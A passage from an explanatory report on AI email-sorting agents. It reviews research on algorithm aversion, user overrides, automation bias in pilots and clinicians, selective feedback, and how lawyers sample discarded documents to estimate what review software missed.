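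Kocielnik and colleagues describe the same reasoning among designers, who often prefer to avoid false alarms because missed chances to help are less visible. The meeting experiment contradicted the designers in a setting where people read every email. When an agent hides mail, avoiding false alarms may keep users happy, but their happiness is then a poor measure of how well the agent serves them.

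None of these experiments archived people's real email and tracked their trust for months. Any prediction of how strongly people would react to an obvious misranking is uncertain, because it comes mostly from experiments that used targets and quiz questions.

A user can also discover a hidden miss. When the client rings to ask where she is, the consultant learns that the agent archived a message she would have immediately recognised as important. She then has reason to wonder what other important messages it archived, and her trust may fall sharply.

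## The experiments on letting people override

A user who finds an important message in the archive can turn the agent off or change how it handles such messages. An override is any way for a user to change, reverse or constrain the agent's judgment. Forecasting experiments suggest that people are far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can override it even slightly. Studies of social media feeds, where people have had such controls for years, give less reason to think that overrides fix the mistakes that matter.

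### Two points of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the effect of small adjustments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up to their studies of people who had seen a model make mistakes. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to forecast the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts, and all participants learned that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

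The researchers randomly assigned people different terms for using the model. Of those who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model. The model was chosen by 76% of those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and by 73% of those who could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount.

People who chose the model used only part of their freedom to change its forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people who could overrule ten forecasts changed 8.5 on average, and only 39% changed all ten.

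A second experiment, with 816 people online, tightened the limit.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The difference between 68% and 71% could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than people who couldn't, because more of them used it.

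An adjustment of two percentiles is very small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5, so people can hardly have expected to correct its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot. They didn't test a limit below two percentiles, and they acknowledge that a tighter one might give people too little control.

The effect also occurs with human forecasters. In a supplementary study, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's from 21% to 41%. This fits the delegation experiments, in which people preferred to decide for themselves regardless of who would decide instead.

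### After the model's errors

Most people in the 2015 studies stopped using the model once they had seen it perform. A third experiment in the 2018 paper, with 818 people online, tested whether people who could adjust the model's forecasts would still choose to use it after seeing how they had done. In a first round of ten forecasts, the researchers made some people use the model's forecasts unchanged, let others adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and let the rest adjust them freely. Everyone then learned the average error of the forecasts they had submitted and chose a method for ten more.

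In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way, usually with adjustments. People who had been able to adjust it in the first round were more willing to use it unchanged in the second (30%, compared with 12% of those who had not). They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, although the model was the same. Part of this gap may instead arise because people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never saw their own errors.

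| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model with free adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

Since people chose their own method, these differences partly reflect the kinds of people who chose each one. There is stronger evidence for the advantage of limited over free adjustment, because the researchers decided who was offered each option, and people offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall. After the first round, they were also about as satisfied with it as others were with free adjustment.

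This predicts that people will keep using an attention agent after seeing false alarms if they can change how it sorts their mail, even in a minor way. But the evidence comes only from short sessions in which people saw every forecast and could adjust any of them.

### Sliders that did nothing

Even a control that does nothing might be enough. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues studied a social media feed with settings whose effects were hard to check. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether the settings worked or only shuffled the posts. When the results weren't what they expected, they often blamed themselves. But controls on the platforms they normally used made little difference to their satisfaction, and many scrolled quickly past what they didn't want.

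A later experiment by a team that included Vaccaro, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no control, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had an identical-looking slider that showed a random selection of posts. The slider in the original experiment had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but the largest difference between any two groups in the new experiment was about 0.13 points. Only about 30% of people with a slider used it. Using the random slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who had it but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without a slider. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users also found small effects.

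Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original fake slider may have been useful by accident. That feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones. In the later experiment, people could get new posts by scrolling. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to doubt that people are easily fooled. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they preferred unless it actually made that more likely.

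A fake setting would therefore probably do little to make an attention agent more popular. The forecasting result doesn't depend on a fake setting, since the two-percentile adjustment did exactly what the researchers promised. The finding about self-blame is more relevant to an inbox. If the consultant has told her agent to "show me anything important from clients" and it archives a client's message, she may decide that she worded the instruction badly and keep trusting the agent.

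### YouTube's buttons

Real controls can also do less than their labels suggest. YouTube offers several buttons for rejecting a recommended video, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested them with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022, *Does This Button Work?*).

The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* randomly assigned volunteers to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal, which was different for each group. In a placebo group it sent nothing, and another group had no button. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to one the person had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model classified the rest.

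"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, according to Mozilla. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One person who rejected a video about a grandmother eating cookie dough was still getting similar medical stories three months later.

The test set a demanding standard, because someone who rejects one video may not want to lose the whole subject. According to 9to5Google, YouTube said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", partly to avoid creating echo chambers. That defence is weaker for an inbox, because a user who rejects a shop's marketing usually wants all of it gone.

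More than a third of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls are Ineffective*. They were nearly right about "Not interested", but "Don't recommend channel" did remove a substantial share of unwanted videos. Someone who still sees more than half of those videos may not notice that the rest have gone. People can therefore underestimate their control as well as overestimate it. Mozilla recommends labelling a button with its result, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of the user's opinion. An attention agent could likewise say "I'll archive everything from this shop except order updates", which the user can check.

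### Instructions in plain language

Language models let people explain what they want instead of pressing "Not interested" and leaving the system to infer why. Researchers have tested this mostly on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), 15 users described the feeds they wanted and tried them over several weeks. They felt more in control, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to.

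Part of the difficulty is that people don't know what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people write a description of a feed. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post they liked or wanted to avoid. The other half wrote a second description with a list of similar things to consider. Each person compared the feed from their first description with the feed from their interview or second description, without knowing which would come first.

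| Second method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, while written guidance made no reliable difference. One person had asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours without naming a sport, and got mostly soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the second feed left soccer out. But the interview could also make a feed too narrow, and some people found theirs repetitive. One Star Wars fan got fewer posts about Star Wars because the extra preferences diluted the main one.

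The same problem would matter more in an inbox than in a feed, where missing a good post does the reader little harm. The consultant can easily say that she wants to see messages from clients and anything with a deadline, but she is less likely to mention an invitation from a conference she has never heard of. These participants rated only the posts they saw, not the ones their instructions had excluded.

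In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) compared plain-language requests with other controls. Ten people tried three versions of a Bluesky feed, from one with simple preference buttons to one that added filters, numerical weights, written requests, explanations and a history of changes. With every control available, nine still used the buttons and only four wrote a request. Most set a general direction first, then made corrections on individual posts as they read.

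More controls didn't always feel like more work. Eight of the ten participants trusted the simplest version to interpret them correctly and nine trusted the fullest, but only six trusted the middle one, which listed their rules without showing what the rules had done to the feed. Ten people are too few to settle the question, but the numbers fit participants' complaints that they couldn't tell whether a rule was catching too much or too little. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of past instructions, each with buttons to strengthen or weaken it. The log would help people revise their instructions, but they would still need to see what each one did to know which to revise.

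### What each override can correct

Apart from asking for approval before it acts, an attention agent can let people override it in several ways. These differ in which of its errors they can correct.

| Override | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a message up or down | Corrects them | Corrects them only if the message is in view |
| "Always show this sender" | Adds some | Prevents them for senders she names |
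| "Never show this sender" | Prevents them | Can add some |
| Threshold slider | Fewer if she moves it towards flagging less | Fewer if she moves it towards flagging more |
| Undo | Removes a rule that caused them | Restores a message once she knows it is missing |
| A view of what the agent held back | No effect | Reveals them if she looks |

Moving a message is the easiest way for the consultant to override the agent, but it doesn't show why she moved it. In the Pilot study, a participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. If the consultant drags a furniture sale to the bottom of her inbox, the agent might learn to put everything from that shop there, including the message with the delivery date for her new desk.

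Rules include the reason for an override, and a rule that hides messages is riskier than one that shows them. Suppose the user in the running example sets the rule "always show my clients", which prevents half of her 0.3 misses a day and adds two false alarms. At half a minute per false alarm, the rule takes up a minute of her day. It saves her 1.5 minutes a day if a miss takes ten minutes to fix and 36 if it takes four hours, so she gains time either way. Now suppose she hides every message containing the word "offer". This removes one false alarm a day, which saves half a minute, but also hides one important message every twenty days. She breaks even if a miss takes ten minutes to fix, but loses 11.5 minutes a day if it takes four hours.

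People may write exclusion rules with less thought. In an earlier seven-person study of Pilot, participants usually planned the filters that included posts, but almost always created exclusions immediately after seeing something they didn't want. One person in the later study excluded a dietary term, which emptied the feed. They noticed because nothing was left, but an inbox missing one message in 120 looks normal.

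Moving a threshold slider only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and users have little basis for choosing a number. Some Pilot participants found numerical weights hard to set, and one chose a weight without reading it, although others missed the weights when they were gone.

Undo helps only if the user knows that something went wrong. It is most useful for reversing her own overrides, because she can go back to her earlier rules when a new one doesn't work as she intended. Several Pilot participants reset or reverted their settings after a change had gone wrong.

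She can find a miss she doesn't already suspect only by using the view of held-back mail. Reading all of it would take up the time the agent saves, but a grouped list would be quicker. If the list shows "70 newsletters, 36 receipts and notices, 4 messages from people you have written to", she can read the four in under a minute. That helps only if the misses tend to be in the small group. Reading a random sample would be more useful for estimating how often the agent misses things than for finding the message it missed today.

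### Whether overriding solves the problem

The forecasting experiments support the idea that people will accept an imperfect agent if they can correct it. But we can't assume their corrections will improve an agent that hides mail, because people can correct only what they see. Participants in the 2018 experiments saw all of the model's forecasts, but the consultant sees 9.5 of her 120 messages unless she looks for the rest.

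In the running example, she could fix little from there. Even if her corrections stopped every false alarm, she would save 1.9 minutes a day and still lose 3 or 72 minutes a day to misses, depending on how bad each one is. Goyal and colleagues found the same dependence on visible results. Six of their ten participants discovered a problem by reading the feed, and in every case the system had gone too far in a direction they had asked for.

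Successful corrections could also make the consultant too confident in her agent. In the third forecasting experiment, people who had adjusted the model rated it more highly relative to themselves and were more willing to leave it alone. This helped them because the model was more accurate than they were. After a few weeks of fixing false alarms, the consultant might stop looking through her archive, even though those fixes have not reduced the misses. No experiment has tested this with email.

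Defenders of overrides can reply that they don't need to correct much. If people would otherwise reject a better judge, a small adjustment that brings them to use it is worth a small loss of accuracy. For forecasts, offering the adjustment reduces average error if

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) × *g* > *a*₁ × *h*

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the shares of people who use the model without and with the option to adjust it, *g* is how much larger people's own errors are than the model's, and *h* is how much their adjustments add to the model's error.

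With the two-percentile limit, the share using the model rose from 47% to 68%. People's own forecasts in the third experiment were 6.3 percentiles worse than the unchanged model. The left side is therefore 0.21 × 6.3, or 1.3 percentiles, and the adjustments are worth allowing if they add less than 1.3 / 0.68 = 1.9 percentiles to the model's error. People moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average, so they would have come out ahead even if every adjustment had been in the wrong direction. (This combines two experiments with the same task but different participants.)

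The reply is convincing for forecasts, but for an inbox it holds only if the agent is worth using in the first place. If the consultant loses only ten minutes to a miss, she is better off with an override that persuades her to use the agent, even if she makes a few bad corrections. If she loses four hours, the same override leaves her worse off unless it also prevents most of the misses.

The limits in the forecasting experiments also protected people from their own bad adjustments, but a tight limit would be wrong for some email. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people know something the algorithm doesn't, as the consultant often does about her own plans. She should be able to force any message into view, since doing so by mistake wastes only seconds. Hiding messages calls for more caution. Pilot applied a stricter test before excluding a post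 on a topic than before including one, because an exclusion that is too broad "silently removes content". Two of its users also wanted to know what would happen if they changed a rule. Before accepting "never show this", an attention agent could list the messages from the past month that the rule would have hidden.

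## What pilots missed when the automated aid stayed silent

People can't override mistakes they don't notice. Aviation psychologists have measured how often people overlook a problem because an automated aid didn't alert them to it, even when the evidence is on their screen. In the best-known experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students used a simple flight simulator. Those with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% of the same events for those without one. The researchers also tested professional pilots in other work.

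### Six unannounced events

In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty undergraduates did several jobs at once for eight sessions of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered a red zone.

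Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another 6. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

These students made an omission error when they missed one of the 6 unannounced events. A commission error is following an automated prompt without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

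| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No prompts |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' results overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 11 more of the ordinary events, but to about 6 fewer of the 12 it failed to announce. That is a good trade if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if one of those 12 events is an engine fire.

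The students made these errors by relying too much on the aid, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44), although they may have said this to explain their errors.

Experts make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message wasn't enough evidence of a fire. In a study of 27 radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong rating.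 A user of an attention agent might make a commission error by stopping what she's doing to read a message wrongly marked "urgent". She will usually notice the mistake as soon as she reads the message, so omission errors are a bigger concern.

### An aid that never changes

Even an aid with a poor record can make people stop watching if it is consistent. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated monitor in four half-hour sessions. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The monitor fixed most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the fault on a meter.

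For one group, the monitor's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of every 16 faults caught for half the people and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People in the second group were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the monitor missed, while those in the first caught far fewer throughout.

The psychologists called this complacency, a term aviation safety investigators already used for a lack of vigilance caused by unjustifiably assuming that all is well. They suggested that people quickly form a fixed opinion of a device that always behaves the same way. Surprisingly, participants whose monitor missed 7 faults in 16 were no better at catching the missed faults than those whose monitor missed 2 in 16, although the experiment had too few people to rule out a modest difference.

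*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, but people who only had to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

If this carries over to email, users will check least on an agent that makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rate every week. An agent whose reliability visibly varied from day to day would keep them more alert, but few people would want to buy it.

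### Why people stop looking

The 1993 result suggests that people miss failures mainly because they are busy with something else, since they could see the faults well when they had no other task. The consultant uses an agent because she has other work, so she is in the situation where people monitored worst.

Failures are also rare. The students' aid left one event unannounced about every 11 minutes, and the agent in the running example misses an important email about every three days. Most checks find nothing, so the consultant would spend about an hour reading discarded mail for each miss she found. Checking less is often sensible, and an outsider who sees only the missed message may unfairly call it complacency.

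That defence is weaker when the system gets worse. Parasuraman and his co-authors turned the monitor off for the last 20 minutes of their 1992 experiment. People who were used to constant reliability caught more faults than before, but fewer than the other group. A user who has sensibly stopped checking a good agent may likewise be slow to start again after an update makes it worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. Someone checking what a personal agent left out may have to search an archive, which takes more work than glancing at a gauge.

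### Warnings, training and a second person

Teaching people about omission errors doesn't seem to prevent them. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. The researchers told some that they could verify the aid's prompts, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid both. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt.

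Students missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events, and none of these measures reliably changed that number. Adding a co-pilot didn't help either, perhaps because the researchers gave the co-pilots multiplication problems to solve. Teaching students about the errors did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6.

The difference makes sense, because people can check a prompt when it appears, but nothing cues them to look for an event the aid doesn't announce. Similarly, a notice in an email app that "AI can make mistakes" might make the consultant look twice at a message marked "urgent", but she still wouldn't know when to search the archive.

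In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied whether professional pilots had to account for their performance. This made no reliable difference, but pilots who felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with. The consultant already answers to her clients for missed messages, so she has a motive to check, but she still has no sign of when to do it.

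### The same errors with medical aids

Researchers have since found omission errors with medical software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe lists of drugs for invented patients. Each list included one dangerous drug. Students missed the danger in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software warned about a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed the danger in 78% of cases. The researchers had told them to double-check every alert against a drug reference built into the system. The false warning may have drawn attention away from the real problem, so the missing alert might not explain the whole increase.

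An AI can cause omissions even when it explicitly withholds its opinion. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. For some conditions, the AI withheld its prediction and displayed "the model defers to you". The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood this didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. They still failed to give a needed treatment more often than when they worked without AI.

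| Task | Missed with no aid | Missed when the aid gave no warning or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | 3% | 41% |
| Prescribing | 49% | 78% |
| Treating breathing failure | 31% | 42% |

The increase in the last row was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession. The result suggests that if an attention agent labels a pile of messages "not sure", the user may assume they probably don't matter, when the label should make her look more closely.

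A newer study shows that an aid can be useful despite these errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 physicians read 750 images with and without AI. They found 54% of abnormalities without AI and 88.5% with it. When the AI missed an abnormality, the physicians missed it too 70% of the time. They might have missed many of those without AI as well, since they missed 46% of all abnormalities on their own. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

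Many experiments with AI can't measure omission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, gave all participants advice before they could change their answer, so it could measure only how often people followed wrong advice.

### An inbox has no gauges

The students could have caught every omission by looking at another part of the same screen. The consultant can catch one only by checking the mail itself. If the agent archives the client's request to move Thursday's call, her calendar still shows the call on Thursday, and nothing else on her screen contradicts it.

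The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how many of an agent's misses she would overlook, and probably far too low for an agent that archives mail. But she also overlooks messages when she sorts her own mail, probably more often than the unaided students overlooked gauges, so she would have missed some of the same messages without the agent.

A second AI could act as a gauge by rereading the archive. Summaries would be harder for it to check, because it would have to notice what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI checkers could tell medical consultation notes containing an error from correct versions of the same notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when something had been added or changed, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

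Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method detected only 37% of notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. To check a summary of the landlord's email this way, a checker would list the email's dates, sums and requests and look for each one in the summary. That should work better than asking another AI whether anything is missing, but the consultant couldn't safely rely on it to catch a missing signing date.

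### What ten quiet days prove

Feedback is one-sided when people learn the results of only some of their decisions. For instance, an employer sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the people she rejected would have done. In the running example, a user who reads only the flagged messages sees 3.8 false alarms a day but none of the messages the agent should have flagged and didn't.

Suppose the agent's recall fell from 95% to 50% and its precision stayed at 60%. She would receive 5 flagged messages a day instead of 9.5, and 3 of the 5 would be important. The agent would seem just as accurate and interrupt her less, but she would miss 3 important messages a day.

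Her trust rises too far if she treats the lack of bad news as evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose she thinks her agent is equally likely to be careful, missing 0.03 important messages a day (about one a month), or careless, missing 0.3 a day. She then hears of no misses for ten days. Her new belief should be

chance it is careful = *Q*₁ / (*Q*₁ + *Q*₂)

where *Q*₁ is the chance of ten quiet days with a careful agent and *Q*₂ the chance with a careless one. The table assumes that misses occur at random.

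| | She would hear of every miss | She would hear of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet days if careful (*Q*₁) | 74% | 97% |
| Ten quiet days if careless (*Q*₂) | 5% | 74% |
| Chance that it is careful | 94% | 57% |

If a user hears of only one in ten of her agent's misses but assumes she hears of them all, she becomes 94% sure of the agent when she should be 57% sure.

People don't always make this mistake. In the experiments in *Constructivist Coding*, people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse afterwards, because they used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the results they hadn't seen. The consultant may similarly assume that any filter loses some mail. The false alarms also lower her opinion of the agent, which could make her more suspicious of what it discards.

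But people who expect an aid to miss some events may still not check for them. The flight students believed that their aid missed 19% of events, three times the true figure, yet they still overlooked 41% of the events it didn't announce.

### Senders who write again

One objection is that people with something important to say will try again. A client who gets no reply will call, and a landlord who needs a signature will send a reminder, so many misses are less harmful than they first appear.

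In the running example, a miss by the agent can lose its user four hours. Suppose a prompt follow-up reduces that loss to ten minutes. She breaks even when the average loss per miss is 55 minutes, so at least 80% of misses would need a prompt follow-up for the agent to be worthwhile. If only half of them got one, the average loss would be 125 minutes and she would lose 21 minutes a day by using the agent.

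Whether a sender follows up depends on what the sender needs, which may have little to do with how much the message matters to the user. The landlord wants the lease signed and will probably write again, but an airline may send only one automatic notice of a changed flight. A friend who invited her to dinner may assume she isn't interested and not ask again. A legal deadline can pass whether or not anyone sends a reminder. Even when the sender writes again, the same agent may archive the second email for the same reason as the first. A phone call avoids that problem, but only some senders have her number.

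Follow-ups also give her a misleading sample of the agent's mistakes. She usually learns of a missed message only when the sender tries again, often in time to limit the damage. She might learn of thirty of the hundred or so messages the agent misses in a year, find most of them easy to put right, and conclude that its misses do little harm.

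## How lawyers check a machine's relevance judgments

Lawyers can learn what a filter missed without waiting for a follow-up, by reading a random sample of what it rejected, called a discard sample. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Lawyers now often let software decide which documents nobody needs to read, a practice called technology-assisted review, or TAR.

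A 1985 experiment with keyword searches showed why lawyers need a check. Blair and Maron asked skilled legal searchers to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each of 51 requests, as described in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). The searchers stopped when they believed they had done so, but on average they had found 20%. Since 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, they saw no sign that they had missed so many others.

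### Labelling, ranking, stopping and sampling

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, five women accused an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of discriminating against female staff. Both sides accepted that software could help search MSL's roughly three million emails, but they disagreed about how to use it. The judge's ruling, Peck (2012), appears to be the first in which a court approved this use of software. Peck pointed out that everyone with a spam filter already uses something similar.

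The plan worked as follows:

1. Senior lawyers for MSL labelled examples as relevant or irrelevant. They took these from a random sample of 2,399 emails and from keyword searches, including some that the plaintiffs suggested.
2. The software learned from the labels and scored every email from 100 (most likely to be relevant) to 0. The lawyers read at least 500 of its suggestions, corrected its mistakes and ran it again, normally for seven rounds.
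3. A cutoff separated the emails that the lawyers would read from those they would discard unread.
4. Before starting the final reading, the lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 discards to estimate how many relevant emails the software had rejected.

Lawyers call the last step an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every email in the sample that wasn't covered by legal privilege, including those it considered irrelevant. The plaintiffs could then object before the final reading began.

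The two sides also argued over the cutoff. MSL wanted to read only the 40,000 top-ranked emails, at $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many highly relevant emails would rank below the cutoff. The plaintiffs complained that the plan didn't say how many relevant emails in the sample of discarded emails would count as a failure. Peck wouldn't set a number in advance. He wrote that one "smoking gun" might mean retraining the software, while several emails that added nothing to the case might not matter.

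MSL's lawyers would read fewer than one discard in a thousand, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the collection. Reading 2,399 random emails is enough to estimate any percentage to within two points, with 95% confidence, whether there are a hundred thousand emails or three million. But for the consultant in the running example, 2,399 messages is three weeks of discards.

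### Whether people would have done better

Peck approved the method partly because research had undermined the idea that lawyers do best by reading everything. Grossman and Cormack had compared software-assisted review with manual review on 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, using mock requests from a 2009 research exercise. Two teams, from the University of Waterloo and the company H5, used software and read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Law students and professional reviewers had labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and the researchers used those labels to estimate how well manual review would have done on the whole collection. A senior lawyer settled disputes about relevance that the teams raised.

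| Subject of request | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
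| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The software-assisted teams were clearly more precise on average. Their lead in average recall could be due to chance, although they had much higher recall on two of the requests. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that manual reviewers had missed on two requests, and judged that 65% of the misses were plain errors and only 4% were debatable. For example, a professional reviewer looking for emails about destroying documents had rejected one that said "I'll be shredding".

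The study shows that software-assisted review can beat manual review, but not that it usually does, because it covers only two teams and Cormack worked on Waterloo's entry. Both teams also had people do part of the review. At Waterloo, a person read every document the team submitted, so the software made the final decision only on which documents to discard. The consultant delegates the same decision if she reads everything her agent flags.

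### Review by language model

Language models can go further and make the final decision on every document. LinkedIn used a tool called Relativity aiR this way in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 antitrust case. LinkedIn said that it had used no labelled training examples and that people were checking samples of each category the tool assigned (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). The plaintiffs didn't challenge the use of AI for final decisions (DLA Piper, *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, 2026), but they asked for the elusion estimates and error rate.

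The judge refused because LinkedIn had met the disclosure rules already in force and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in what it handed over. That is hard for the plaintiffs to do, because the elusion estimate is one of the few things that could reveal such a deficiency. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends the ruling on the grounds that the steps of review, including validation, stay the same whichever software does the predicting.

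A week later, another judge in the same district approved much stricter terms in *James v. Cerebras*. These included a discard sample at 95% confidence, an elusion rate of at most 3% and a record of changes to the AI's instructions, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) explains that the terms differed because the two sides in *Cerebras* had agreed to share this information.

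Courts have also ordered parties to share samples of personal material. In a 2025 case described in JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, a judge let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity because its relevance "may sometimes be a subjective question".

The result of any such check depends on who reads the sample. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert had read a random 1,000 of them and found 73 relevant. Against the expert's judgments, Relativity aiR's recall was 88%, compared with 64% for an older process that combined machine learning with junior lawyers. But the junior lawyers could veto documents only in the older process. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same veto to aiR as well, its recall fell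 to 59.5%. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant.

Experts also disagree with themselves. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier work in which one expert judged the same documents at two different times. Of the documents the expert marked relevant at least once, only 60–81% were marked relevant both times. The consultant is the best judge of what matters to her, but she too might mark some discards differently a week later.

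### What an empty sample proves

Suppose a lawyer reads *n* random discards and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of all discards is relevant, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If MSL's lawyers had found no relevant emails among 2,399 discards, they could have been 95% confident that at most 0.125% (3 / 2,399) of all discards were relevant. Up to about 3,700 of the nearly three million discards could still have been relevant.

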